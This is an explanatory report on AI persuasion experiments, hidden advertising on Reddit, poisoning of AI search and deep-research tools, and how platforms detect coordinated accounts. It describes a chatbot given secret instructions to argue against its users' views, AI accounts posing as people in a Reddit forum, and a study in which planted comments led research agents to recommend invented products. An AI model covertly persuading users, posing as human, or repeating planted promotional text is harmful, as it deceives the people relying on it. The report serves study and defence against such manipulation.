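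In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months after their policy conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If persuasion fades at a similar rate on Reddit, most of the changes of mind credited to the Zurich accounts would have faded too.

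### Eight weeks of covert arguing

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that tried to persuade its users without their noticing. The researchers built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, it had secret instructions for some of them. Whenever a conversation touched on something like jobs or taxes, it was to add a sentence or two against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

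The eight weeks changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 95% interval for the first figure is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter in a close election. Participants knew when they agreed to take part that they might see persuasive material, but they did not know the assistant's instructions.

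Users who received the secret instructions were also slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

### Why the results differ

Both studies found that an AI can change people's opinions when they argue with it, but the studies differed in how often that happened. In the covert group, four in ten users never saw universal basic income mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic that comes up easily and added features to the assistant to make it come up more often.

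On their three-question scale, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and the covert instructions 0.034, about a tenth as much. The instructions raised the share of users who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those users comes to about 0.07 (0.034 / 0.51). Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, leaving a factor of about five.

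The dose probably explains part of the rest. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of information matters a great deal. Time also plays a part, because participants answered the questions minutes after the open conversation, while some in the covert group had last read an argument weeks earlier. Among covert participants whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the previous 24 hours, the effect was about three times as large as in the whole covert group, though this comparison is not randomised. Users whose conversations offered more openings read over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

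The Zurich accounts concealed that they were AI, whereas Velez and colleagues' assistant was openly an AI but concealed that it was arguing with its users. Posters in ChangeMyView had asked for the argument and read replies with a median length of 226 words. Their situation was therefore much closer to the open conversation, and a high success rate would be expected from the later studies.

Hiding the persuader's identity may therefore matter less than getting people to listen. The open chatbot was very persuasive even though its users could tell what it was doing, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A false persona may be useful mainly for getting an AI into a forum that would ban it if its identity were disclosed. Claiming to be a doctor or a survivor might also make an argument more persuasive, but none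 of these studies compared the same argument with and without such a claim.

Political operators have difficulty finding people who want to argue about their subject. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend 14 minutes on an argument outside a paid study. The Zurich team could reply to almost any post because it could take whichever side the poster opposed. An operator with one message would have to wait for somebody to raise the subject, or raise it and risk looking like a campaigner. Sellers have an easier time because people often ask on Reddit which product to buy.

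## Hidden advertising on Reddit and Reddit's countermeasures, 2024–2026

People ask Reddit what to buy because they expect answers from strangers who have nothing to sell. Many shoppers add the word "reddit" to a product's name when they search Google, a habit that Reason magazine called "the Reddit hack" in 2022. Peter Vijeh points out in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* that companies therefore have a good reason to plant paid opinions on the site.

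Chatbots have made Reddit threads more valuable to advertisers. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have deals to use Reddit's content, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Google's deal is reportedly worth $60 million a year. The marketing company Profound analysed over four billion citations and found that ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and the search tool Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site. Profound helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, so it benefits if companies believe this finding.

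Answer-engine optimisation (AEO) is the business of planting or shaping web content so that chatbots and AI search repeat it. Some of it is honest, such as when a company rewrites its own product pages so that a chatbot can summarise them correctly. It becomes astroturfing when the company posts as a satisfied customer.

Most of the fake accounts on X failed because nobody saw their posts. A planted comment on Reddit can be effective with very few readers if its thread already appears in search results. It can also remain effective for years. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke.

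### Accounts, questions and replies

Agencies that want to advertise covertly on Reddit need accounts that look trustworthy. Reddit shows an account's age and its "karma", a score based on other users' votes, so agencies buy old accounts or prepare new ones with weeks of ordinary comments. They wait for somebody to ask for a recommendation, or plant the question with one account and answer it with another. The reply names the client, and the agency may buy votes to move it up the thread.

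Reddit accounts and engagement are cheap to buy. In November 2026, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found new accounts on sale for about 9 cents, accounts registered in 2022 for 56 cents, and upvotes for 2 cents. One vendor charged 20 cents for a comment from an aged account. Another, whose price list Vijeh saved in September, charged $9.99, or about $7 each for an order of a hundred. The more expensive comments may come from better accounts or stay up longer, but nobody has tested either vendor's claims.

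Novaknown also calculates that 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to put a planted post in the range that chatbots quote, which may typically be around 20 upvotes. Buying them may not get the post quoted, though, and Reddit cancels some bought votes.

In 2024 a service called ReplyGuy advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". According to 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*, a customer entered a company name and web address, and the software suggested keywords, looked for matching discussions and posted replies from its own pool of accounts. In the examples on its website, AI-run accounts recommended a text-to-speech product and a debt consolidation programme. ReplyGuy told customers to think of a Reddit post as an investment, because future internet users would come across it.

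Reddit banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator showed off. A company spokesperson said Reddit would treat this kind of posting as spam or content manipulation, both of which break its rules. ReplyGuy's examples were probably its best work, so the bans suggest that crude hidden advertising did not last long on the site.

### Trap Plan

The marketing agency Trap Plan promoted *War Robots: Frontiers*, a free giant-robot combat game, by hand and described the campaign in case studies published in early 2025. It made more than 40 posts in gaming forums such as r/gaming and r/PlayStation5, each "tailored to the tone and culture of its community", according to Notebookcheck's *Marketing company Trap Plan gets caught boasting about astroturfing Reddit*. Some were short clips, and others took the form of "I found this game…". Staff played the game to record fresh footage. A later case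 study gave a total of 100 posts and comments.

Members of r/Games found the case studies in November 2025, and the agency deleted them. Its chief executive, Pavel Beresnev, told Kotaku (2025) that the agency had worked with the game's publisher, My.Games, on a marketing campaign but posted on Reddit independently and without the publisher's approval. He described the posts as an experiment "without using bots or fake accounts".

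If that is true, Trap Plan still hid who was behind the posts. Employees who pretend to have stumbled on a game are astroturfing even if their accounts are real. If the agency did act alone, the publisher got free publicity from a deception it had not ordered. Nobody outside the two companies can check this.

Trap Plan claimed 1,500 installs and a rise in concurrent players from double digits to over 300, according to Spilled's *Marketing agency publicly brags about running deceptive astroturfing campaign*. That would be about 38 installs for each of the 40 posts. The agency was using these figures to promote itself to future clients. It also ran other marketing for the same publisher at some point, so the posts may not account for all of the growth. The deception seems to have done the game little harm. PC Gamer expected angry players to flood the game's Steam page with bad reviews, but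 found only one that mentioned the campaign.

### The ban at r/biohackers

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell many of them as unapproved treatments. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators wrote, "companies are using us for AEO". They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI.

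Moderators removed one thread because they believed its question was planted. The poster asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After other people had replied, the poster added a link to the app, "since people keep asking". According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator said the app's makers had created the thread and used bots for some of the comments. However, a real patient who was asked about the app might have added the same link.

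The ban stops companies from starting threads about peptides there, but it also stops members who have taken one from starting a thread to ask whether a side effect is normal.

### Planted comments and AI research tools

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech, measured how easily a planted comment can get into an AI system's answer. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* covers "deep research" tools, which turn a user's question into many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and the best brunch in a city, to three open-source tools, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

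Between 17% and 23% of the pages the tools retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, mostly Reddit. In almost every topic, at least one of these pages appeared in the results for two or more differently worded questions. Someone who wants to influence the answers therefore doesn't need to guess what a user will ask.

The researchers considered it unethical to post on the live web, so they intercepted the search results before they reached the tool. To the short extract from one popular page, they added a sentence of about 13 words promoting something they had invented. If the tool did not retrieve that page, nothing changed. For a question about Mexican food near Austin, the sentence praised a restaurant called Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

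| Tool | Altered page retrieved | Report named the invented product | Same, counting only runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The paper's abstract gives the range in the last column, 38% to 51%. The middle column, 22% to 37%, is a better guide to how often a user would see the product, because it includes the runs in which the page never came up. For Co-STORM, that figure is about 31% (0.61 × 0.51).

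The added sentence made up about a third of the altered search extract, so it was more prominent than a comment in a long thread would be. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested complete Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of each. The planted text was then at most 4% of what the tools read, but the reports still named the product in 18% to 31% of runs.

The attack's success varied widely by topic. Once a tool had retrieved the altered page, it named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect the models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. In questions about supplements for weight loss or muscle, few forum pages came up repeatedly, and the attack almost never got started.

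After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of supplement forums said they were already seeing attempts of this kind, so the researchers ran a further test with Co-STORM. They took 460 questions from such forums and added a nonexistent compound to text the tool could retrieve. The compound appeared in 46 reports, or 10%. The questions were more varied than in the main test, and the altered text reached the tool in only 99 cases.

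These figures may not apply to commercial products. The three tools used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be harder to fool. The researchers could not test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep research tools without posting false information on real sites, so they only counted citations. About 12% of the citations from Google's tool were to sites where anyone can post, compared with 0.4%, or three out of 748, from OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure seems inconsistent with Profound's finding about ChatGPT, but Profound looked at a different set of products, and a tool may also read pages that it doesn't cite.

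The study also assumes that the planted comment stays up long enough for a search engine to index it. It did not measure how many comments moderators would have deleted first. On the other hand, it put the planted text at the end of each page, while a real advertiser could buy votes to move a comment higher.

Defending the tools is difficult. Software that looks for unnatural writing detected the planted sentences little better than chance, because they were smoother than ordinary Reddit comments. A tool can stop the attack by ignoring sites where anyone can post. The researchers say this makes the reports worse, but the scores they measured fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale misses what a reader loses when first-hand experience disappears. That may be true, but their measurement does not show it.

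Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can hardly forbid a comment recommending a restaurant just because it might mislead a language model. The researchers think the problem is mainly for AI companies to solve, since their tools give a random comment almost the same weight as a government website. Reddit's spokesperson replied that such strategies can backfire when users notice that a comment isn't authentic. That is reasonable for people reading the thread, but someone who reads only the chatbot's answer has no chance to notice.

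### 51,129 comments about knives

None of this shows how much hidden advertising Reddit contains. Novaknown asserts that a significant share of what people read there is probably not written by who it claims to be, but its evidence is prices and past incidents, which cannot establish a share. Vijeh tried to measure the share in one small area.

Vijeh runs a website for knife collectors and collects comments from six forums about knives. He used a language-processing model to find brand names and a list of phrases such as "should I buy" to identify threads where someone wanted a recommendation. His data had 51,129 comments. In it, 987 accounts had written at least ten comments each, and together they mentioned brands 1,471 times in the buying threads.

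He then scored each account on how often its comments named a brand, with extra weight for naming the same one every time. He checked whether the top 5% (49 accounts) wrote more of the recommendations than their general activity would explain.

To find out, he left every brand mention in its place and shuffled the account names among them 1,000 times. Each account kept the same number of mentions, but its preference for certain threads no longer affected the result. On average, the 49 accounts had 7.9% of the mentions in buying threads after the shuffle, compared with 11.3% in reality. For one brand, their actual share was 31%, against 8% expected by chance.

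The absolute difference is small, at 166 mentions instead of 116, or about one extra recommendation per account. The result also depends on when Vijeh collected the comments. An earlier version with 21,673 comments showed almost no difference (7.6% against 7.1%) because Vijeh had saved the threads soon after they opened, before most of the recommendations were posted.

The way he chose the 49 accounts may explain part of the gap. Nearly every comment in a buying thread names a brand, so a helpful person who mostly answers buying questions will score high on naming brands, be among the 49, and turn up in buying threads more often than the shuffle predicts. The extra weight for repeating one brand reduces this problem but may not remove it. The 31% figure needs even more caution, since a brand singled out for its extreme figure will look more suspicious than one picked at random.

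Even if the concentration is real, it doesn't explain why these people keep recommending the same brands. Fans of a knife maker or regulars on its forum would do this for free. An employee might also do it in their spare time without being told to, which would be a hidden interest but not a campaign.

Vijeh also collected the full Reddit histories of the 49 accounts to look for other signs of paid posting. He expected that paid accounts might be young, have wiped histories, or post about little except knives. The accounts were typically 4.5 years old and active in 66 forums, the same as a comparison group. This rules out a campaign that used new accounts to post only about knives. It is weaker evidence against a more careful campaign, because vendors sell old accounts with varied histories that would look the same as ordinary enthusiasts' accounts here.

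Public comments can't settle the question, but other kinds of evidence could:

- A contract, an invoice or an agency's report to its client would show payment directly. Trap Plan's posts came to light this way, through its own case studies.
- An undercover buyer could order a few comments from a vendor, see which accounts deliver them, and then look at what else those accounts recommend. New York's attorney general used a similar method against sellers of fake reviews.
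- Reddit's own records could show that several supposed strangers log in from the same device. This would prove common control, though not who paid.
- Accounts that all dropped one brand and took up another in the same week would look like accounts with a new client. This is suggestive, and weaker than the rest.

The second method raises an ethical problem because the buyer would be paying someone to deceive real forum members, much as the Zurich researchers deceived theirs, unless the order named a harmless product.

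### Moderators and automatic detection

Reddit depends heavily on unpaid moderators, who run each forum and write its rules. They made more than half of all removals between July and December 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026). Moderators know their subject and can tell when a question sounds staged, but they can see only posts and public profiles, not login records. Some marketers avoid them by opening their own forum, which the client's agency moderates.

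Ordinary members help by calling out suspicious accounts, and at least one forum is dedicated to this. It works best when the people behind the accounts are careless, as Trap Plan was, and it also produces false accusations. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) examines people who repeatedly posted a mushroom emoji on Reddit, and argues that repetitive posting doesn't prove that an account is automated. People post like bots for their own reasons, even on a site that offers little prospect of money or fame.

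Reddit's staff use automated systems as well, and in 2026 the company published several figures about them:

| What Reddit counts | Reported amount per day |
|---|---|
| Accounts removed | About 100,000 |
| Spam posts and comments stopped by the updated AI systems | About 25,000 |
| Views of spam that blocking prevented | Up to 23 million |
| Fake votes cancelled | Nearly 2 million |

Reddit removes four accounts for every spam post that the new systems stop, so it probably removes many accounts before they have posted anything. This fits the company's statement, quoted in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), that it checks signals as soon as somebody opens an account. Language models then search the remaining accounts' posts for coordinated patterns that older filters missed.

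According to PPC Land, the 23 million figure refers to content that Reddit blocked before people could see it. It must therefore be an estimate of the views that Reddit prevented, not the amount of spam that people saw.

Reddit also said that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. This is the most useful of its claims because it covers spam that reached users. But Reddit can only measure exposure to spam that it eventually recognises, so the figure would exclude planted recommendations that nobody identified. If a campaign switched from obvious spam to believable comments that went undetected, measured exposure would fall.

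Shanzila Ahmed of the marketing firm ReachLLM said that ChatGPT quotes some of her agency's posts quickly, while Reddit removes others at once. According to TechCentral.ie, marketers treat posting, removal and reposting as routine. At 20 cents or even $10 a comment, they can afford to have quite a few removed.

### Labels and human verification

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that automated accounts would have to identify themselves. From 31 March, Reddit began putting an "[App]" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways. "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine," Huffman wrote, according to Social Media Today. Accounts on Reddit's developer platform got one version of the label, and other registered or identified bots got another, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*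 (2026).

A reader can infer much less from a missing label, because an honest developer will register a bot that converts units or summarises links, but a covert advertiser has no reason to register one.

Reddit introduced human verification for undeclared bots, to confirm "a person behind the account, not who that person is". It applies only when Reddit's systems detect suspicious activity, such as posting faster than a person could. Huffman said such cases would be rare, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

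Reddit began by verifying suspect accounts with passkeys and the face recognition built into phones, and was considering World ID. By November, according to Novaknown, suspect accounts could also use World ID. Government identity documents are an option only where local law requires them, as under the age-check rules in the United Kingdom, Australia and some American states.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
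|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Someone, or some software, controls the secret key for this account | How many other accounts they control |
| Face ID or Touch ID | A person whose face or finger is registered on this phone was present | Who they are, and how many accounts they have confirmed on the same phone |
| World ID | A person once enrolled in front of a scanning device | Who they are, and whether they still control the account |
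| Government ID | A checking service has seen a named person's document | Whether that person writes the posts |

A passkey replaces a password. The phone, computer or password manager keeps a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the website, usually after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The website never receives the key. Passkeys protect well against stolen passwords but are only moderate evidence that a user is human, because a skilled operator can write software that holds keys and answers challenges.

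Face ID is stronger on this point. The phone checks whether the face in front of it matches the one its owner registered, and reports only the result. Huffman called this kind of check "the most lightweight way" and said that it actually requires a human (Lakhani, 2026, *Reddit Wants to Verify You Are Human. Its Users May Not Cooperate*). But one employee of a marketing agency can pass the check for thirty accounts on the same phone.

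World ID comes from a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's eyes and checks that they haven't enrolled before. The person then gets a digital credential that can prove to a website that they are a unique human without giving their name. A website can use it to refuse a second account to the same person, which passkeys and Face ID can't do. If Reddit did this, an agency with thirty accounts would need to find thirty people, but Reddit may not, since its stated aim is only to confirm that a user is a person.

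Some people would rent out their identity, as Amazon reviewers already do with their shopping accounts. The price of an account would still rise well above 9 cents, which would matter more to bulk account sellers than to an agency with a few good accounts.

None of these checks can detect whether someone is paying the user. Trap Plan's staff would have passed every check in the table because, according to the agency, they were real people using real accounts. A freelancer paid $10 for a comment would pass too. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would also have passed, since a researcher stood behind each one. That is probably true of a face check, although Reddit caught most of those accounts by other means.

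Verified people may also use AI to write. Huffman called this "annoying" but said it would be part of how people communicate, so Reddit allows it and lets individual forums set stricter rules. An agency could have a chatbot write all of its recommendations and an employee post them by hand without breaking Reddit's rule on bots. The agency would still be breaking the rules against spam and manipulation, but to enforce them Reddit would have to recognise the posts as advertising, and the identity check doesn't help with that.

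Since late 2025, Reddit has also offered verified profiles to brands and publishers so that companies can take part under their own names. This helps companies that want to answer customers openly, but it doesn't appeal to those whose products sell better when a stranger recommends them.

### Digg's relaunch and shutdown

Digg, a site where users vote on links, was Reddit's main rival until a badly received redesign in 2010. In March 2025 its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian announced that they would revive it. Rose wanted moderation that was subtler than deleting posts. He told Fortune (2025) that if someone kept swearing in a meditation forum, the site might let them post but show the posts to only 2% of the audience.

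The new Digg opened to the public in January 2026, and spammers arrived within hours. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, they wanted the search ranking that came with links from a well-known site. The team banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside anti-bot companies. In March the company closed the site and laid off staff. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, as writing that none of these measures was enough and that a community platform loses its foundation when it can't trust its votes and comments.

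Reddit faces similar spammers and has stayed open, probably because it has two decades of history. It can compare a suspicious account with millions of established ones, and its forums have experienced moderators who notice when a newcomer promotes a product. At the new Digg every account was new, so spammers at first looked much like real members. Reddit's revenue, which was $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, also helps it pay for detection that a start-up can't afford.

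Digg's failure is therefore a warning mostly for new communities. It may also protect Reddit from competition, since a new rival has to fight off bots before it has enough users to be worth visiting.

Rose returned to Digg full-time in April, and in May the site relaunched at a new address as a news aggregator, starting with AI news. The company now says its job is to find the people who can tell signal from noise, according to disassociated's *Social news aggregator digg returns as AI and social media news aggregator* (2026). This avoids part of the problem, because a site that follows chosen experts depends less on votes from strangers. But Tech Edition's *Digg returns with a new focus on AI news aggregation* notes that Rose's announcement gave no details of how Digg would keep bots out.

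### Anonymity and authenticity

One argument for checking that more users are real people is that someone who asks which supplement to take, and gets an answer from its manufacturer, may come to physical harm. Forum members can look at a poster's history, but chatbot users usually see only the recommendation. Unpaid moderators do much of the work against hidden advertising, and at r/biohackers they gave up on a whole subject. Reddit also sells advertising next to what it calls human conversation and licenses the same conversation to AI companies. It is fair to ask Reddit to do more to confirm that its users are human.

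Novaknown argues that Reddit has little reason to look hard for fake posts because it earns money from them as well as from real ones. This is only partly convincing. Fake posts bring in advertising views today, but Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for human opinions and would pay less if they came to believe the opinions were advertisements.

The first argument against identity checks is that some people need to be anonymous. Reddit doesn't ask for real names, and many users open a throwaway account to ask about an illness, a debt or a violent partner. Members of r/biohackers discuss drugs that they may have bought illegally. That forum has one of the worst problems with hidden advertising, but its members would also be among those with the most to lose from an identity check.

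Reddit promises that no verification system will reveal a user's identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to anyone else. This is easy to believe for Face ID, because the face data never leaves the phone. For World ID and government documents, users have to trust a third party with an iris scan or a passport. They also have to trust that Reddit won't extend the requirement to more people. A commenter on Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) wondered how long it would be before everyone had to submit. Age-check laws give that worry some basis, since they already require Reddit to ask some people for more information than it says it wants.

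The type of check also matters for people Reddit flags by mistake. If one in a thousand flagged accounts belongs to a real person with odd habits, a quick look at a phone is little trouble for them. If the check were an Orb scan, some of them would have to travel to a scanning site or leave Reddit.

Harold Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, mentioned biometric checks for everyone who comments, but said he wasn't advocating them. His caution seems right for hidden advertising, because universal checks would end anonymity for everyone without stopping paid human posters. They would do more against account farms, and a site with no established members, like the new Digg, might reasonably accept the loss of anonymity. Reddit's policy of checking only suspect accounts preserves more of its users' anonymity, but it also lets advertisers keep using throwaway accounts.

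## How platforms find and remove coordinated accounts, and how well it works

Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when their accounts look suspicious. Platforms identify suspicious accounts from sign-up and login records, individual accounts' behavior, similar wording, and groups of accounts that act alike. Language models have weakened some of these signals much more than others.

### Sign-up and device data

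An operator who opens thirty accounts needs thirty phone numbers or email addresses. The platform records the internet address, device and time of each login, so it may notice that thirty seemingly unrelated accounts share one phone or rented server. This evidence doesn't depend on what the accounts post, so using a language model to write the posts doesn't hide it. Such evidence helped Meta link scattered clusters of Spamouflage accounts to one operation in 2023.

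In late 2025, for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts tested how hard it is to register accounts without human help. They work with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Their software rented phone numbers and email addresses and used them to sign up. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube let the software register without solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. X and Instagram usually required one, so the researchers used a service that solves them. They couldn't automate sign-up on VKontakte, a Russian network, because it registers users only through its mobile app.

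Login data has limits as evidence. Families and offices share connections, and a careful operator pays for a separate IP address for each account. DiResta points out that even a confirmed location does not identify the sponsor.

### The behaviour of a single account

Bot detectors look at features such as how often an account posts, when it is inactive, how old it is and how many followers it has. Botometer, a widely used research tool for Twitter, combines more than 1,000 of them. On a large collection of labelled accounts, 93% of those it flagged were bots (its precision), and it caught 91% of the bots (its recall). But most of the labelled datasets predate ChatGPT, and an AI-run account can look normal on every feature. As described earlier, a standard detector rated nearly all of the fox8 accounts as human.

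*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an account's habits change over time. The software writes each action as a letter, such as T for a post, r for a retweet and p for a reply, with dots for long pauses. It then cuts the string into pieces and calculates how much each piece differs from earlier ones. People change their habits a little from one session to the next. Some bots hardly change, while others change abruptly, perhaps because someone bought the account and repurposed it. @TEN_GOP, the Internet Research Agency's fake Tennessee Republican account, switched between natural-looking and repetitive stretches.

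This method found bots with 86% precision and recall, slightly worse than Botometer, but it used only 20 features. It is well suited to detecting aged accounts that have been sold, because buyers will probably use them differently from their first owners, even though the registration dates are old.

### Similar text

The simplest way to find a campaign is to look for accounts that post the same sentences. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how well this and other signals work when a language model writes the posts. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then inserted invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, so they knew which channels were fake. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four posts with the campaign's message.

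Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Signal | Score when the campaign makes it easy | Score after a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 (every channel copies one text) | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords it) |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 (posts carry a link) | No better than guessing (no link) |
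| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 (all post within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims without names) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

An operator with a language model can defeat the detectors in the first three rows at almost no cost. The detector in the last row turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. It found campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English as easily as campaigns in a single language.

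A score of 0.87 or 0.94 can still leave anyone acting on the results with mostly false leads. When the campaign posted once a day, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to it. The others were ordinary channels that happened to resemble each other even more. The test campaigns also used new channels and a single language model. A real operator with aged channels could be harder to find, while one who posted carelessly would be easier.

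Antonakaki and Ioannidis also repeated the test inside a simulated Telegram in which language models wrote the ordinary posts too. Every detector failed, because the simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times more than the real ones did. If more real users let chatbots write their posts, campaigns will become harder to identify by their wording.

### Accounts that act alike

A detector can also ignore what accounts write and look at what they share. Suppose two accounts each shared 50 links last month, out of 10,000 links in circulation. If both had chosen at random, they would on average have

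50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25

links in common. Most pairs would have none. Twenty in common is 80 times the average, and chance practically never produces it. Either the accounts have a common source or they have a common operator.

Small overlaps are much weaker evidence, because a platform compares every account with every other. About one random pair in 500 would share three or more links. A set of 100,000 accounts contains about five billion pairs, so around ten million innocent pairs would share that many by chance. The threshold has to be high enough that coincidences don't far outnumber the real cases.

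People also don't choose links at random. Suppose each account takes 25 of its links from the 100 stories that everyone is discussing and 25 from the other 9,900. The average overlap is then

25 × 25 / 100 + 25 × 25 / 9,900 ≈ 6.3

which is 25 times higher than before, although nobody has coordinated anything. About one pair in 20 would have ten links in common. Popular links therefore have to count for less. A common method weights each link by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 people shared gets a weight of log₁₀(2) = 0.3, and one that only ten people shared gets log₁₀(1,000) = 3. One obscure link in common then counts as much as ten popular ones.

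The score also needs a correction for very active accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' total posts. Two accounts with 50 posts each and 20 matches score 20 / 50 = 0.4, while two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches score 100 / 2,000 = 0.05. Without this correction, the researchers' software ranked big news channels above the planted campaigns, because news channels that cover the same events publish similar posts.

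Once the software has a score for each pair of accounts, it links the pairs above the threshold and looks for clusters. The same approach works with retweets, hashtags, posting times or the accounts that people follow. Rewording posts with a language model changes none of these signals, so an operator has to disguise them separately.

The fox8 accounts that passed as human show the difference. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that two network methods caught practically all of them. They ran the same methods on 32 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to influence operations:

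| Method | fox8: precision | fox8: recall | 32 campaigns: precision | 32 campaigns: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same retweets | 99% | 100% | 43% | 71% |
| Same hashtags | 100% | 21% | 46% | 81% |
| Same posting times | 99% | 100% | 64% | 95% |
| Change in behaviour | 94% | 94% | 89% | 88% |

Half the accounts in each test were genuine, so a method that flagged every account would reach a precision of 50%. Two of the network methods averaged below that across the 32 campaigns. These methods depend heavily on the operator's habits. The retweet method was almost perfect on one Chinese and one Ugandan campaign but found none of the fake accounts in nine others.

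The behaviour method did much better, but the researchers trained it on known accounts from the same campaign they tested it on. The result therefore shows how well it can find the rest of a network after investigators have found part of it. Its error rate also matters much more when fake accounts are rarer than they were in the test. A precision of 89% and recall of 88% on equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts imply that it wrongly flags about 11% of genuine accounts. If only one account in 100 were fake, a search of 10,000 accounts would correctly flag 88 fakes and wrongly flag about 1,080 genuine accounts. A platform can use such a tool to choose which accounts to investigate, but it shouldn't remove accounts on that basis alone.

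Operators are also changing how their accounts behave. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for finding fake accounts, analysed newer accounts for the NATO centre's report and found that they interact less with one another and more with journalists and influencers, whose posts already have readers. This change matches the behaviour of the X accounts that Alethea found, and it would remove some of the links between fake accounts that network methods rely on. In a debate about Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles to be fake, though that percentage depends on its own method.

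### Real people who look coordinated

When a union asks 500 members to share a petition at noon, their accounts post the same rare link in similar wording within minutes of each other, just as a botnet's would. This pattern shows that the members coordinated, which is legal and normal, but not that anyone lied about who they were.

Researchers who have only public data often can't tell whether coordinated accounts are authentic. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, used 11.3 million tweets about Britain's 2019 general election. Earlier work had marked the most similar accounts in that data as coordinated. The researchers state that the data can't establish whether those accounts were authentic. Some may have been ordinary Labour or Conservative activists.

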